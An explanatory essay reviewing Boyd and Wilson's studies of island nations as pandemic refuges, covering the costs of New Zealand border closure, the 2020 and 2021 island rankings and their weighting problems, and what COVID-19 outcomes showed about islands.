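# Boyd and Wilson's studies of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics

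## The argument for island refuges and the cost of closing a border

An island refuge is an entire island nation that keeps out a global catastrophe, carries on with its own people and economy, and afterwards helps the rest of the world rebuild. The idea in this form comes largely from two New Zealanders, Matt Boyd, research director of the consultancy Adapt Research, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago. Starting in 2017, they published papers, several with Michael Baker, on whether a country like New Zealand could shut out a severe pandemic and what that would cost. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Boyd and Wilson compared 20 island states as potential refuges, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest.

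A global catastrophic risk most commonly means the risk of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within months to years, which is the definition in *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilization. A pandemic could kill half of humanity, far more than the 10% threshold, and still leave some four billion people to recover. A refuge is a place or facility meant to preserve some people, and perhaps some of civilization, through the catastrophe. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) distinguishes open refuges, which keep some contact with the outside, from closed ones, which allow none. Much of the cost of closing a border depends on whether any contact remains.

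### From bunkers to nations

Earlier writers on refuges mostly imagined small, well-hidden ones. The economist Robin Hanson thought a refuge for about a hundred people could be enough, and suggested populating it with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since so few survivors could not run an industrial society. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, proposed "surface-independence" as the gold standard, meaning a refuge underground, in ice or in space that is cut off from both the catastrophe and desperate survivors. Such isolation creates difficult engineering problems, such as making food chemically and getting rid of waste heat.

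Islands are a cheaper kind of remote refuge. Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, looked for places with a population of 100 to 1,000, fresh water, high ground and preferably no airfield. They favored Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a scientific station, 3,000 km from Réunion. It has no large trees, so survivors without shipbuilding materials might never be able to leave. They also thought that large islands with universities and armed forces could become centers of reconstruction after a collapse. They guessed that New Zealand alone could maintain technology at roughly a mid-20th-century level, and that its people could repopulate the Earth within several centuries.

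Boyd and Wilson studied whole island nations as refuges. They considered only those with more than 250,000 people, reasoning that a larger population has a better chance of restarting a technological society. In an interview for North & South's *The Scholar of Doom* (2021), Boyd said that a few people on Pitcairn might well survive, but they could no longer do brain surgery or build rockets, and humanity might fall back thousands of years. A nation also already has farms, power stations and a government, so nobody has to build the refuge from nothing. But five million people with international airports and relatives abroad are much harder to isolate than 45 scientists.

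### The argument in four premises

Set out step by step, the case for island refuges is this:

1. A pandemic could devastate every region that stays connected to the rest of the world.
2. An island nation can keep the pathogen out.
3. Its people can sustain technological society on their own and later help to rebuild it elsewhere.
4. Preparing for this in advance is worth the cost.

The island rankings address the third premise. The need for any refuge depends on the first, which Boyd and Wilson support mainly by pointing to what biotechnology might make possible. A new virus could combine the infectiousness of measles or influenza with the lethality of rabies or Ebola. In a University of Otago press release, Boyd described the worst case as the release of several genetically engineered organisms at once.

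Beckstead (2015) raises the obvious objection to refuges in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* He argued that a refuge helps only if three things happen: a global catastrophe occurs, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilization recover in a way that nobody outside could. Most catastrophes on his list fail the second or third condition, either because they are "overkill" and would destroy the refuge too, or because they are "underkill" and would leave so many people and resources that the refuge would make no difference.

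His doubt about pandemics is about underkill, since he thinks one is very unlikely to leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors. Submarine crews can stay under water for more than 90 days. More than a hundred "largely uncontacted" peoples live far from any travel route, and infecting them all would take a special effort, such as spraying pathogens from aircraft. He also cites the immunologist Peter Doherty, who wrote that "No pandemic is likely to wipe out the human species".

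But Boyd and Wilson's argument only requires a pandemic that leaves no working technological society outside the refuge, a much weaker condition than leaving no other survivors. Beckstead concedes most of this point. He writes that people in a refuge might be the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced civilization, particularly if such civilizations arise only through a rare combination of cultural circumstances, though he adds that success would not be guaranteed. That caveat applies more strongly to a bunker, whose occupants would have to start again from stores and memory, than to a country that has kept its power grid and medical schools running.

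His other main argument is that refuges add little to the world's total stock of people, food and skills. Again, this is true of a bunker but false, or at least much weaker, for a country of 25 million that exports food. He also allows that a refuge might contribute most through coordination, because scattered survivors would struggle to organize themselves. A functioning state provides that coordination. Turchin and Green reply that the probability of a catastrophe falls quickly as its size increases, so a fair share of those too big to survive unaided should be only slightly too big, and a refuge could help people survive them. This reply carries less weight because they don't estimate that share.

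The remaining objection is that the pandemic would have to be bad enough to break every large mainland state and yet spare the island. If even one major country holds out, the island is useful but not essential. Baum and Adams think that any catastrophe China survived more or less unscathed would almost certainly not end civilization. Migratory birds could also carry a pathogen to the island even if its border were closed. Beckstead deliberately left aside how likely each catastrophe was, and the case from biotechnology shows that such a pandemic is conceivable but not how probable it is. The first premise is therefore established only as a possibility, and mainly for engineered pathogens.

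It is also in tension with the second. SARS and Ebola were relatively controllable because people usually pass them on only after severe symptoms begin. A pathogen able to spread through every connected region would probably be transmitted earlier in the infection or spread faster, which would leave an island less time to close its border.

McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, found that strict quarantine of ships delayed or excluded the 1918 influenza in at least four places, including American Samoa and Australia. Few other places in the Pacific escaped, which suggests that remoteness alone did not protect the ones that did. In *Small islands and pandemic influenza*, Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues (2009) used a model and found that relatively few island nations could stay free of pandemic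 influenza by cutting travel alone. Most would need screening and quarantine as well.

### What closing New Zealand would cost

The fourth premise is about money, and Boyd and Wilson did the calculations for it before they ranked any islands. In *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* (PLOS ONE, 2017), Boyd, Baker and colleagues built a spreadsheet model of New Zealand with and without a closed border. They called it a proof of concept.

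They began with two imaginary pandemics scaled from New Zealand's influenza records. In Scenario A, the virus infects 40% of the population, sends 2.75% to hospital and kills 0.275%, or 12,400 people. This death rate is half that of European New Zealanders in 1918, on the assumption that modern care would save some of the sick. Scenario B infects 50% and kills ten times as many people, 124,000 or 2.75% of the population. Hospital admissions are the same in both scenarios because they doubted that hospitals could take more patients. Even Scenario B's death rate is well below the 10% that usually defines a global catastrophe.

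They put a monetary value on deaths using the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), one year of life in full health, which they valued at NZ$45,000, about the country's output per person. They discounted future years at 3% and allowed for the health care a person would later need. On this basis, saving a child under five is worth NZ$1.288 million, someone in their late thirties NZ$994,000, and someone in their late sixties NZ$521,000. The average death in the model has a high monetary cost because the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 2009 killed many children and younger adults. With NZ$20,225 for each hospital stay and smaller sums for doctors' visits and lost health, an uncontrolled pandemic costs NZ$14.4 billion in Scenario A and NZ$120.6 billion in Scenario B. Hospital bills account for only about NZ$2.5 billion of either total, and nearly all the rest is the value of the lives lost.

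The main cost of closing the border is lost tourism. In the base case, no passengers enter but cargo keeps moving, with ship and air crews confined to their vessels or to special port facilities. This is an open refuge in Baum and Adams's terms. On an average day New Zealand had 151,251 foreign visitors spending NZ$125 each, or about NZ$18.9 million a day and NZ$3.4 billion over 26 weeks. Subtracting this loss from the NZ$14.4 billion benefit of a successful 26-week closure in Scenario A leaves a net benefit of NZ$11.0 billion. The estimate excludes the cost of guarding the border because customs staff and military patrols already exist.

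They then let trade shrink by half or stop altogether. Scenario B with a 12-week closure and no trade shows how the arithmetic works. Imports and exports together came to NZ$1.96 billion a week, so 12 weeks without them cost NZ$23.5 billion. Trade then climbs back in a straight line over another 12 weeks, at half its normal level on average, which adds NZ$11.8 billion. That makes NZ$35.3 billion for trade, and the same method gives NZ$2.4 billion for tourism. In billions of New Zealand dollars:

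120.6 − 35.3 − 2.4 = 82.9

The table gives the net benefit for the other combinations, assuming that closure works. The rows with normal trade leave out any recovery period after reopening.

| Pandemic (share of population dying) | Trade during closure | 12 weeks (NZ$ billion) | 26 weeks (NZ$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A (0.275%) | normal | +12.8 | +11.0 |
| Scenario A | halved | −5.6 | −21.2 |
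| Scenario A | none | −23.2 | −52.5 |
| Three times the deaths of A | none | +0.4 | −28.9 |
| Five times the deaths of A | none | +23.9 | −5.3 |
| Scenario B (2.75%) | normal | +119.0 | +117.2 |
| Scenario B | halved | +100.6 | +85.0 |
| Scenario B | none | +82.9 | +53.7 |

If trade continues normally, the benefits of closing the border easily exceed the costs, even in a pandemic milder than that of 1918. Without trade, closure is worthwhile only in a much worse pandemic, and its length matters a great deal. By the same arithmetic, about a year of closure without any trade would cancel out the benefit in Scenario B.

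These trade losses probably overstate the cost of closing the border. The model compares a closed New Zealand with one where tourists and cargo keep arriving as usual while the pandemic kills up to 124,000 residents. In a pandemic severe enough to require a refuge, most trading partners would already have stopped trading, so the border closure would not be the cause of that lost trade. The authors add that some exports would only be delayed, because timber can stay in the forest and milk powder in the warehouse. However, the model also leaves out the damage from running out of imported fuel, medicines or spare parts, which could matter more than the lost sales in a long isolation.

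The figures also depend heavily on closure working. Boyd and colleagues did not estimate how likely that is. They assumed that closure prevents every case, and added one variant in which it fails and the delay only reduces cases and deaths by 10%. In Scenario A, a failed 26-week closure costs the country a net NZ$3.7 billion, while a successful one with the same gradual return of tourists gains NZ$9.3 billion. A 26-week closure therefore breaks even at a success rate of about 28%, and a 12-week closure at about 15%. In Scenario B, closure pays even if it fails, so long as trade continues, but if trade stops for 26 weeks, the break-even rate rises to around 50%. It is doubtful that New Zealand could count on odds like these, since Boyd and colleagues told governments to assume "a relatively high possibility" of closing too late or failing later.

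The model compares New Zealand's lives with New Zealand's income and does not include any value for preserving civilization, so a finance ministry with no interest in the far future could accept the result. This helps the refuge argument, because a country might prepare out of self-interest and protect everyone else's prospects as a by-product. Boyd's own reasons are broader, as he calls his approach utilitarian and counts future generations among those who benefit.

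### The Treasury's method, and a list of diseases

In a second study, published in 2018, the team repeated the analysis with CBAx, the New Zealand Treasury's cost-benefit tool. Wilson, Boyd and colleagues had already presented the results as slides in *Modelling the Potential Costs & Benefits of Protecting an Island Nation* (2017). CBAx includes productivity, taxes, welfare payments and pensions, and it discounts future costs and benefits at 6% a year instead of 3%. Over 50 years, successful closure was worth NZ$7.86 billion in Scenario A, somewhat less than in the first study, and NZ$144 billion in Scenario B, somewhat more.

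The time horizon matters more than either total. Over ten years the benefit of closing in Scenario A shrinks to under NZ$1 billion, and over five years closing is a net loss of NZ$2.88 billion, because tourism revenue is lost immediately while the benefit of the lives saved builds up over decades. A government facing an election within three years would see the loss before the benefit. If life-years are given no monetary value, closing in Scenario A is still a net loss of NZ$2.60 billion even over 50 years. In Scenario B, closing is a net gain at every horizon, starting at NZ$44.9 billion over five years. The new method left the case for closing against a very severe pandemic intact but made the case for closing against a 1918-like one look much less robust.

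The authors also called for legal preparation. In a 2018 University of Otago release, they said the Prime Minister and Cabinet should have the power to close the border after less than a day of deliberation. Wilson and colleagues had pointed out that New Zealand's epidemic law relied on a list of named diseases and might not cover a new pathogen. They also suggested protecting politicians from lawsuits and compensating the tourist industry.

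In *Border closure for island nations?*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson (2020) examined which diseases should trigger a closure. They reviewed the World Health Organization's priority diseases, a list of possible bioweapons and the diseases named in the International Health Regulations. For each disease, they considered whether it spreads between people, whether existing measures could control it, and how many of the infected it might kill. They concluded that only four might justify closing a border: a new influenza about as severe as that of 1918 or worse, smallpox, an unknown natural disease with respiratory spread, and an engineered one. They wanted health officials to agree on measurable thresholds for these four before an outbreak.

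COVID-19 began to spread as Boyd and Wilson were finishing their paper. From early information, they estimated that it killed about 1% of cases and concluded that full closure was probably not justified, though targeted travel restrictions might be. Hogan and Krieble (2020), in *New Zealand's pandemic response*, had also warned in February that travel bans were likely to be ineffective. Yet Boyd and Wilson's judgment seems at odds with the 2017 model. If 40% of the population had caught the virus and 1% of them had died, 0.4% of the country would have died, well above the toll in Scenario A, for which the model favored closing as long as cargo kept moving. Deaths concentrated among the old would have lowered the value of the lives saved, and Boyd and Wilson did call such decisions borderline. Still, they had already studied closing New Zealand's border and hesitated when a possible reason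 to do so arrived, which is a fair argument for setting the thresholds in advance.

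## How the two papers scored and ranked the islands

Boyd and Wilson ranked island nations mainly by how likely they were to feed themselves, keep the power on and avoid social breakdown after closing their borders. Their first ranking appeared online in September 2019, a few months before COVID-19, and in print in February 2020. They presented it as a demonstration of a method, with example rankings from illustrative data.

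### The 2020 ranking

Boyd and Wilson ranked 20 countries. To be included, a country had to be a sovereign state recognized by the United Nations, have more than 250,000 people, and have no land border or bridge to another country, according to the news site ScienceAlert.

Boyd and Wilson set a minimum population because they wanted refuges that could restart a technological society. Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020) reported that Wilson thought this would take many different kinds of technical expert. The exact figure seems to be a rough judgment, since Boyd gave it as 200,000 in his interview with North & South. Some very small countries still meet the minimum. Iceland came third with about 364,000 people, one seventieth as many as Australia, though it is not clear that it could sustain brain surgery and rocket engineering by itself.

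For each country they collected published data in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society, and averaged them into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.68 and Iceland 0.64. No other country reached 0.50, not even Malta or Japan, which have relatively high incomes. The countries that did best had a high GDP, were somewhat remote, and produced enough food or energy for themselves. The University of Otago attributed Australia's first place to its vast oversupply of food and energy. Several of the other countries had no energy supplies of their own, and also lacked the political stability and social capital (roughly, trust and cooperation among citizens) needed for a recovery.

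Iceland, in third place, scored 0.07 below Australia but more than 0.14 above Malta, in fourth. Moderately different choices of data could therefore reorder the top three, but it would take a much bigger change to move another country into the top three.

Boyd and Wilson thought Iceland might reach first place by overcoming its limited food production. Felton (2019), in *If Disease X Hits, Study Suggests This Is Where Humanity Should Go*, quotes their suggestions that Iceland produce more food, waste less, and give people the root vegetables that now go to animals. If all nine domains counted equally, the improvement would have to be very large, because a rise of 0.63 in one domain lifts the average by 0.07, which only brings Iceland level with Australia.

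### The 2021 ranking

Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, repeated the exercise with five additional factors and more recent research on catastrophes and resilience. They built the score from 14 "global macroindices", published indices that compare countries worldwide. Boyd told North & South that the variables included self-sufficiency in food and energy, social cohesiveness, resilience and location.

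With ready-made indices, anyone can look up the same numbers and repeat the calculation. But such an index usually combines many smaller measures, using weights its makers chose for some other purpose, so the final score includes many choices that Boyd and Wilson never made.

Australia again scored 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. Boyd and Wilson also compared the result with early COVID-19 data, in which islands had done relatively well. The table below combines the two rankings. Global & Disaster Medicine, a University of Toledo website, lists the full 2020 ranking, and Baum and Adams name the ten top-rated islands of 2021 without numbering them. The last column therefore gives scores for the top three and only marks the other seven.

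| Rank in 2020 | Country | Score in 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | New Zealand | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Iceland | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 4 | Malta | below 0.50 | top ten |
| 5 | Japan | below 0.50 | top ten |
| 6 | Cape Verde | below 0.50 | – |
| 7 | The Bahamas | below 0.50 | top ten |
| 8 | Trinidad and Tobago | below 0.50 | top ten |
| 9 | Barbados | below 0.50 | – |
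| 10 | Madagascar | below 0.50 | – |
| 11 | Cuba | below 0.50 | top ten |
| 12 | Mauritius | below 0.50 | – |
| 13 | Fiji | below 0.50 | – |
| 14 | Maldives | below 0.50 | – |
| 15 | Sri Lanka | below 0.50 | top ten |
| 16 | Comoros | below 0.50 | – |
| 17 | Solomon Islands | below 0.50 | – |
| 18 | Jamaica | below 0.50 | top ten |
| 19 | Philippines | below 0.50 | – |
| 20 | Vanuatu | below 0.50 | – |

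The same three countries ranked highest in both papers, in the same order. New Zealand's score fell by 0.04 and Iceland's by 0.06 from the first paper to the second, but the two papers used different sets of measures, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that either country became a worse refuge.

The rankings below third place are much less stable. Cuba, Sri Lanka and Jamaica entered the top ten, while Cape Verde, Barbados and Madagascar dropped out. Jamaica had been 18th out of 20, so it rose by at least eight places in about two years. The country can hardly have changed that much, so the method is the likely cause. Choosing a fourth or fifth refuge from these lists would therefore depend mostly on which indices were used.

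The top three in the 2020 ranking, Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, have some outside support. In *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'*, King and Jones used a qualitative method to look for places that might keep some of their complexity through a worldwide collapse. They shortlisted New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland, and thought New Zealand, not Australia, had the greatest potential. The 2020 ranking excluded the United Kingdom and Ireland because they share a land border.

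### How the weights can change the winner

Both papers rank the islands using a composite indicator, a single score that combines several measures. The measures have different units, such as calories and kilometers, so they must first be put on a common scale. One usual method gives the worst country on each measure a 0, the best a 1, and the others a proportional score in between. Researchers then have to decide how much weight to give each measure.

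An invented example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose the candidate islands produce between 2,000 and 12,000 kilocalories of food per person per day and receive between zero and five foreign visitors per resident each year. Island A produces 12,000 kilocalories and has four visitors per resident, so it scores 1.0 for food and 0.2 for isolation. Island B produces 6,000 kilocalories and has 1.5 visitors per resident, so it scores 0.4 for food and 0.7 for isolation.

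| Invented island | Food | Isolation | Both count 50% | Food 40%, isolation 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.60** | 0.52 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | **0.58** |

Island A scores higher with equal weights. If food counts for 40% and isolation for 60%, A scores 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 and B scores 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, so Island B ranks first. The scores are equal when food counts for about 45%. A shift of five percentage points from equal weights can therefore change which island a government should prepare, and it is hard to see what evidence could show whether 45% or 50% is the right weight.

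Boyd and Wilson said in 2020 that further research should determine the best weights. Boyd has since become more doubtful that research alone can do this. He co-authored the review by Jehn and colleagues, who say the available evidence cannot settle whether low inequality matters more than domestic fertilizer production. They think many such questions are about values, so technical analysis cannot settle them. They suggest a separate index for each hazard, and perhaps for prevention, response and recovery, with a combined score whose weights the user can change.

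Jehn and colleagues counted how often the literature named each country as resilient or gave reasons to think it was, rather than calculating a weighted score. Australia came up most often. The count partly reflects how much attention each country has received, since they note that New Zealand is one of the most studied countries in the field. The literature they counted also includes Boyd and Wilson's papers, so the count does not independently confirm the island rankings.

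### Plenty of food and a porous border

The more basic problem is that an average lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, whatever the weights. Island A wins with equal weights because it has a lot of food, even though four visitors a year arrive for every resident. If one of them brings in the pathogen, the food is not much use. To serve as a refuge, an island must both keep the disease out and sustain itself afterwards.

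Multiplying the scores works better than adding them because it makes it harder for a high score on one measure to offset a low score on the other. Island A gets 0.45 (the square root of 1.0 × 0.2) and Island B gets 0.53 (the square root of 0.4 × 0.7), so Island B now ranks higher even though food and isolation count equally. An island that scores zero on either measure gets zero overall.

Another solution is to set a minimum. Boyd and Wilson did this for food in a later ranking, published in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2022), which Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again led. They first removed every island that would produce less than 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, then compared the rest by averaging their ranks on 13 indicators. A pandemic ranking could also set a minimum for border control and leave out any country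 that could not close its border in time, however much food it produced.

The same study gives a reason to doubt how much Australia's food surplus should count. In normal conditions Australia produces 12,938 kilocalories per person per day, almost six times the minimum, and New Zealand produces 9,569, more than four times the minimum, so neither would starve. The extra food could help feed survivors elsewhere, which matters for rebuilding, but it does little for the refuge's own survival. A score that stopped rising once a country had enough food would probably narrow Australia's lead.

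It also gives Iceland 11,660 kilocalories, more than New Zealand, although food was the weakness that supposedly kept Iceland from first place in 2020. Both can be true if the two studies measured food differently, but then Iceland's rank depends heavily on the measure used.

### Measures taken while trade still works

Most of the obvious measures describe a country that is trading normally. GDP includes exports and tourism, and food production relies on tractors that run on diesel, which New Zealand imports. A closed refuge would lose this trade, and even an open one would have few trading partners left if the pandemic were bad enough. The score therefore describes how well a country is doing before it becomes a refuge, although it is meant to show how well the country would do afterwards.

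Boyd and Wilson conceded much of this in 2022. They wrote that some earlier work on refuges, including their own, may have put too little emphasis on trade. They also wrote that New Zealand looks well placed on broad indicators, but that most of its systems may not be resilient to major shocks. Their later list of indicators includes access to trading partners, which they could judge only qualitatively.

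This is a serious concession, though it weakens the claim that the islands are safe more than the claim that some are safer than others. A score of 0.71 is not a 71% chance of survival, and ranking first means only that the other candidates look worse. Fiji and Jamaica need imported fuel too. If losing trade would harm every island about equally, the ranking holds, but all the candidates are less safe than they seem. If it would harm highly industrialized islands most, the ranking could change as well.

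The data also reflect conditions at a particular time. When Global Voices wrote about the ranking in January 2020, Australia was fighting huge wildfires and the Bahamas, the highest-ranked Caribbean country, was still recovering from Hurricane Dorian. Boyd and Wilson considered exposure to natural hazards but acknowledged that future climate change needed more attention.

### Wealth counted several times

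High GDP helped a country in the 2020 ranking, and many other possible indicators tend to rise with GDP. Among the six islands that Boyd and Wilson tabulated in their 2022 study, the three richer ones (Australia, New Zealand and Iceland) all did better than the three poorer ones (Indonesia, Mauritius and the Philippines) on internet use, quality of infrastructure, social cohesion, social capital and secondary education. In a simple average of 13 indicators, those five would make up 38% of the score. If they mostly reflect income, the average would unintentionally give income a very large weight.

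Jehn and colleagues note a similar link in another index of catastrophic risk, whose proxies for resilience, such as economic stability, education and business environment, all depend strongly on how rich a country is. They do not object to this, since richer countries have more resources and tended to get through COVID-19 better. Wealth is therefore reasonable to include, but counting it five times is a problem.

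Still, the rankings reflect more than wealth. Japan and Malta scored below 0.50 in 2020, and Cuba entered the top ten in 2021 as the wealthier Barbados left it. Boyd told North & South that he understood the "white-saviour criticism" that the three top-ranked countries are largely European. He answered that they are the best suited at present if the aim is to preserve technology, and that places like Jamaica or Fiji could also become refuges with the right measures. His answer is fair if the indices measure technological capacity, but weaker if they partly measure how similar a country is to those where such indices are designed.

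A sound index can also be unsuitable for islands. The Global Health Security Index rates how well countries have prepared for epidemics, but Boyd, Baker and Wilson found in *The Global Health Security Index* that higher scores predicted lower COVID-19 mortality only in countries that were not islands.

### Tasmania, the South Island and other missing candidates

A national score averages over places that differ greatly. Sydney and Auckland have busy international airports, and an infected traveler is much more likely to land there than in Hobart. Boyd and Wilson raised this problem in 2020, when they asked whether large islands within countries, such as Tasmania, Hokkaido in Japan or the South Island of New Zealand, might be better refuges.

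Tasmania is excluded only because it is not a sovereign state. Baum and Adams put its population at 541,500, more than twice the minimum and well above Iceland's. Jehn and colleagues describe it as possibly "a refuge in a refuge", with a temperate climate and a large farm sector. Boyd suggested to North & South that Tasmania and the South Island could work together in a catastrophe, connected by flights between Hobart and Christchurch. Each is further isolated by sea from its country's largest cities, and together they would have more people and a more complex economy than either has alone.

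The rule against land borders is also questionable. Western Australia has about 2.7 million people and shares land borders with two other parts of Australia, yet Baum and Adams show that it kept COVID-19 close to zero for almost two years. They conclude that being an island is an advantage for a refuge but not a requirement. Taiwan also kept its case rate low, but it doesn't qualify because it lacks United Nations recognition.

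It can still make sense to rank whole countries, because a national government has the army, the customs service and the power to ration fuel, and a province may depend on it for all of these. Jehn and colleagues kept to the national level in their review partly because many people live in regions that could not grow enough food for themselves. But Western Australia did close its border to the rest of the country, so a province can sometimes isolate itself. A good ranking would at least score Tasmania separately.

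### Speed and consent

In 2020 Boyd and Wilson listed two further gaps that seem more important than the choice of index. One was how quickly each country could close its border once a threat appeared elsewhere, which they had left largely unexplored. Remoteness is a poor substitute for speed, because a plane crosses the Tasman Sea in a few hours. A remote country whose cabinet hesitates for two weeks may be worse off than a nearer one that acts in a day.

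Boyd and Wilson also did not know how the people of a chosen island would feel about it. Preparing a refuge means spending public money on an unlikely event and perhaps turning away desperate outsiders, so even a high-scoring island could fail as a refuge if its people reject the idea. The only reactions from the time are anecdotal. Global Voices found that Caribbean social media users were mostly amused by the ranking, and some already thought they lived in one of the best places on Earth. Others found it amusingly ironic that people from the rich North might one day scramble to get in, and joked about keeping them out.

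## What COVID-19 showed about islands as refuges

The second premise of the refuge argument is that an island nation can keep a pathogen out. Until 2020, the evidence for this came mostly from models and the 1918 influenza pandemic. COVID-19 tested it on dozens of islands at once.

### The first nine months

Boyd and Wilson took the islands' good results against COVID-19 as support for their ranking, but the data in their 2021 paper ran only to September 2020.

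The support was weak, largely because of the data. Boyd (2026), in *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong*, later argued that early comparisons were misleading because they relied on reported deaths. Countries with strong institutions found and reported more of their deaths, and some countries that seemed to do well had just failed to record theirs. Kelman (2021), in *Pandemic and postpandemic islandness*, points out that for many islands, "no cases" meant no confirmed cases. Kelman also lists Thailand and Vietnam, alongside New Zealand and Greenland, among the places that went months without confirmed local transmission, so early success was not limited to islands.

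Some very small islands kept the virus out much longer. According to the World Health Organization, most of the territories with no recorded case in September 2021 were small islands, such as Nauru, Tonga and Tuvalu. Pitcairn was another. *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* (Griffiths, Walters and Casey, 2024) describes a population of about 31, half of them over 60, more than 2,000 km from the nearest referral hospital. Its council acted aggressively to delay the virus's arrival. These islands came closest to excluding the virus completely, but they are far too small to qualify for Boyd and Wilson's rankings.

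### The top-ranked islands after two years

On 18 January 2022, Baum and Adams looked at the ten top-rated islands in the 2021 ranking. They gave official counts of infections and deaths, as well as estimates from the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation that are meant to include unreported ones. The table shows the estimates, with the United States and China for comparison.

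| Country | Estimated infections per 100 people | Estimated deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Australia | 57.9 | 10.8 |
| Iceland | 72.7 | 18.3 |
| Japan | 11.0 | 56.1 |
| Sri Lanka | 26.1 | 84.3 |
| Cuba | 45.2 | 110.4 |
| Malta | 47.1 | 119.3 |
| Jamaica | 78.6 | 155.2 |
| The Bahamas | 107.5 | 272.9 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 65.3 | 339.9 |
| United States | 98.6 | 298.5 |
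| China | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The three top-ranked countries also had the fewest COVID-19 deaths of the ten, which supports Boyd and Wilson's ranking. But being an island did not guarantee a low death rate. Trinidad and Tobago lost a larger share of its population than the United States did.

Infections test the second premise more directly than deaths do, and the results for infections are much worse. By these estimates, Australia had more than one infection for every two residents and Iceland nearly three for every four. Iceland had few deaths because only about one infection in 4,000 was fatal, and vaccines and medical care did much to keep that rate low. A pathogen that killed 10% of those it infected would have killed about 7% of Icelanders if it had spread as widely. Iceland's low death rate therefore isn't evidence that it could have kept such a disease out, though it would surely have guarded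 its border more closely against one. Of the ten, only New Zealand had kept infections very low.

All of Australia had long stretches with almost no COVID-19 cases before late 2021. The highly infectious Omicron variant then began spreading, and most of the country relaxed its borders in December. Australia therefore kept the virus under control for well over a year, and by the time it largely stopped trying, most of the benefit of control had gone.

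### Refuges with a land border

Western Australia did not relax its border with the other states until 2022. On the same January day, it had 49 official cases per 100,000 people, compared with 8,011 in New South Wales. Tasmania, an island that had reopened, had 1,954, or 40 times Western Australia's rate. China, where the pandemic began, has more than 22,000 km of land border with 14 countries, but its estimated death rate was below New Zealand's. Some observers suspect that China underreported its deaths, but Baum and Adams think its numbers were still low overall.

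Baum and Adams conclude that being an island "may not even be a particularly important factor", which goes too far. Western Australia is remote enough to function much like an island. China kept the virus down with lockdowns, mass testing and surveillance that many countries would not accept. After two undocumented migrants brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, the authorities tested more than 280,000 local people. They also picked these two cases because both had succeeded, so the cases don't show how often places with a land border fail as refuges.

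Their more useful contribution is the idea that a refuge may have some contact with the pathogen, provided that it contains each outbreak and avoids massive harm. This favors open refuges, which can support people outside as well as their own residents. Western Australia and China were both open refuges. Western Australia, where mining made up 47% of output, kept exporting iron ore and was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20.

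Boyd and Wilson had not planned for managed isolation, New Zealand's system of quarantining returning travelers in supervised facilities. Boyd told North & South that he had not foreseen it because the idea had been to close the border completely. New Zealand instead let its citizens come home if they spent 14 days in quarantine. Infections escaped from quarantine several times, and the country had to eliminate the outbreaks that followed. For a refuge that still lets people in, the second premise should therefore be that the island must keep out most infections and eliminate the rest.

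Outbreaks are harder to end when the pathogen spreads faster. If each infected person infects three others, measures that block just over two thirds of transmission will end an outbreak. If each infects ten, they must block more than nine tenths. In a postscript written in April 2022, Baum and Adams reported that cases had started to rise in Western Australia in February, after the state slightly relaxed its border restrictions, and that it gave up its refuge policy on 2 March. Hong Kong had suffered a surge with many deaths, and Shanghai was under a lockdown so strict that food ran short. Baum and Adams suggested that refuges may not be viable against a pathogen as infectious as Omicron unless they close completely.

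Boyd and Wilson still count Western Australia as a success because it held out until most people could get vaccinated. They call planning the exit from isolation the "refuge endgame". Their verdict is fair for COVID-19, but Western Australia's success depended on a vaccine arriving. After a collapse elsewhere, a refuge might have to develop and manufacture one alone.

### Closed borders in 193 countries

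*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 sovereign jurisdictions, 48 of them islands, and so avoided the problem of hand-picked cases. Unlike the 2020 ranking, it counted Ireland and the United Kingdom as islands. Its main outcome was age-adjusted excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. This measure avoids most of the error from unreported COVID-19 deaths.

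Islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 in other countries. This large difference is the best evidence that islands have an advantage.

The authors then classified countries by strategy. They judged that only Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan had clearly pursued exclusion/elimination, which aims to keep community spread at zero. These five averaged −2.1 excess deaths per 100,000, slightly fewer deaths than in normal times, while the other 188 averaged 166.5. Earlier studies had also put Iceland, Japan and South Korea in the exclusion/elimination group. Moving them there would hardly change the result, since Iceland and Japan also had negative excess mortality.

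They measured border closure using the strictest level in the University of Oxford's tracker of government responses, level 4, which means a ban on arrivals from all regions or a total closure. A country at level 4 could still let its own citizens in. About 83% of jurisdictions reached this level at some point. Among the 39 islands that did, those that spent longer at level 4 tended to have lower excess mortality, with a correlation of −0.62 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Elsewhere the correlation was only −0.13 and not statistically significant.

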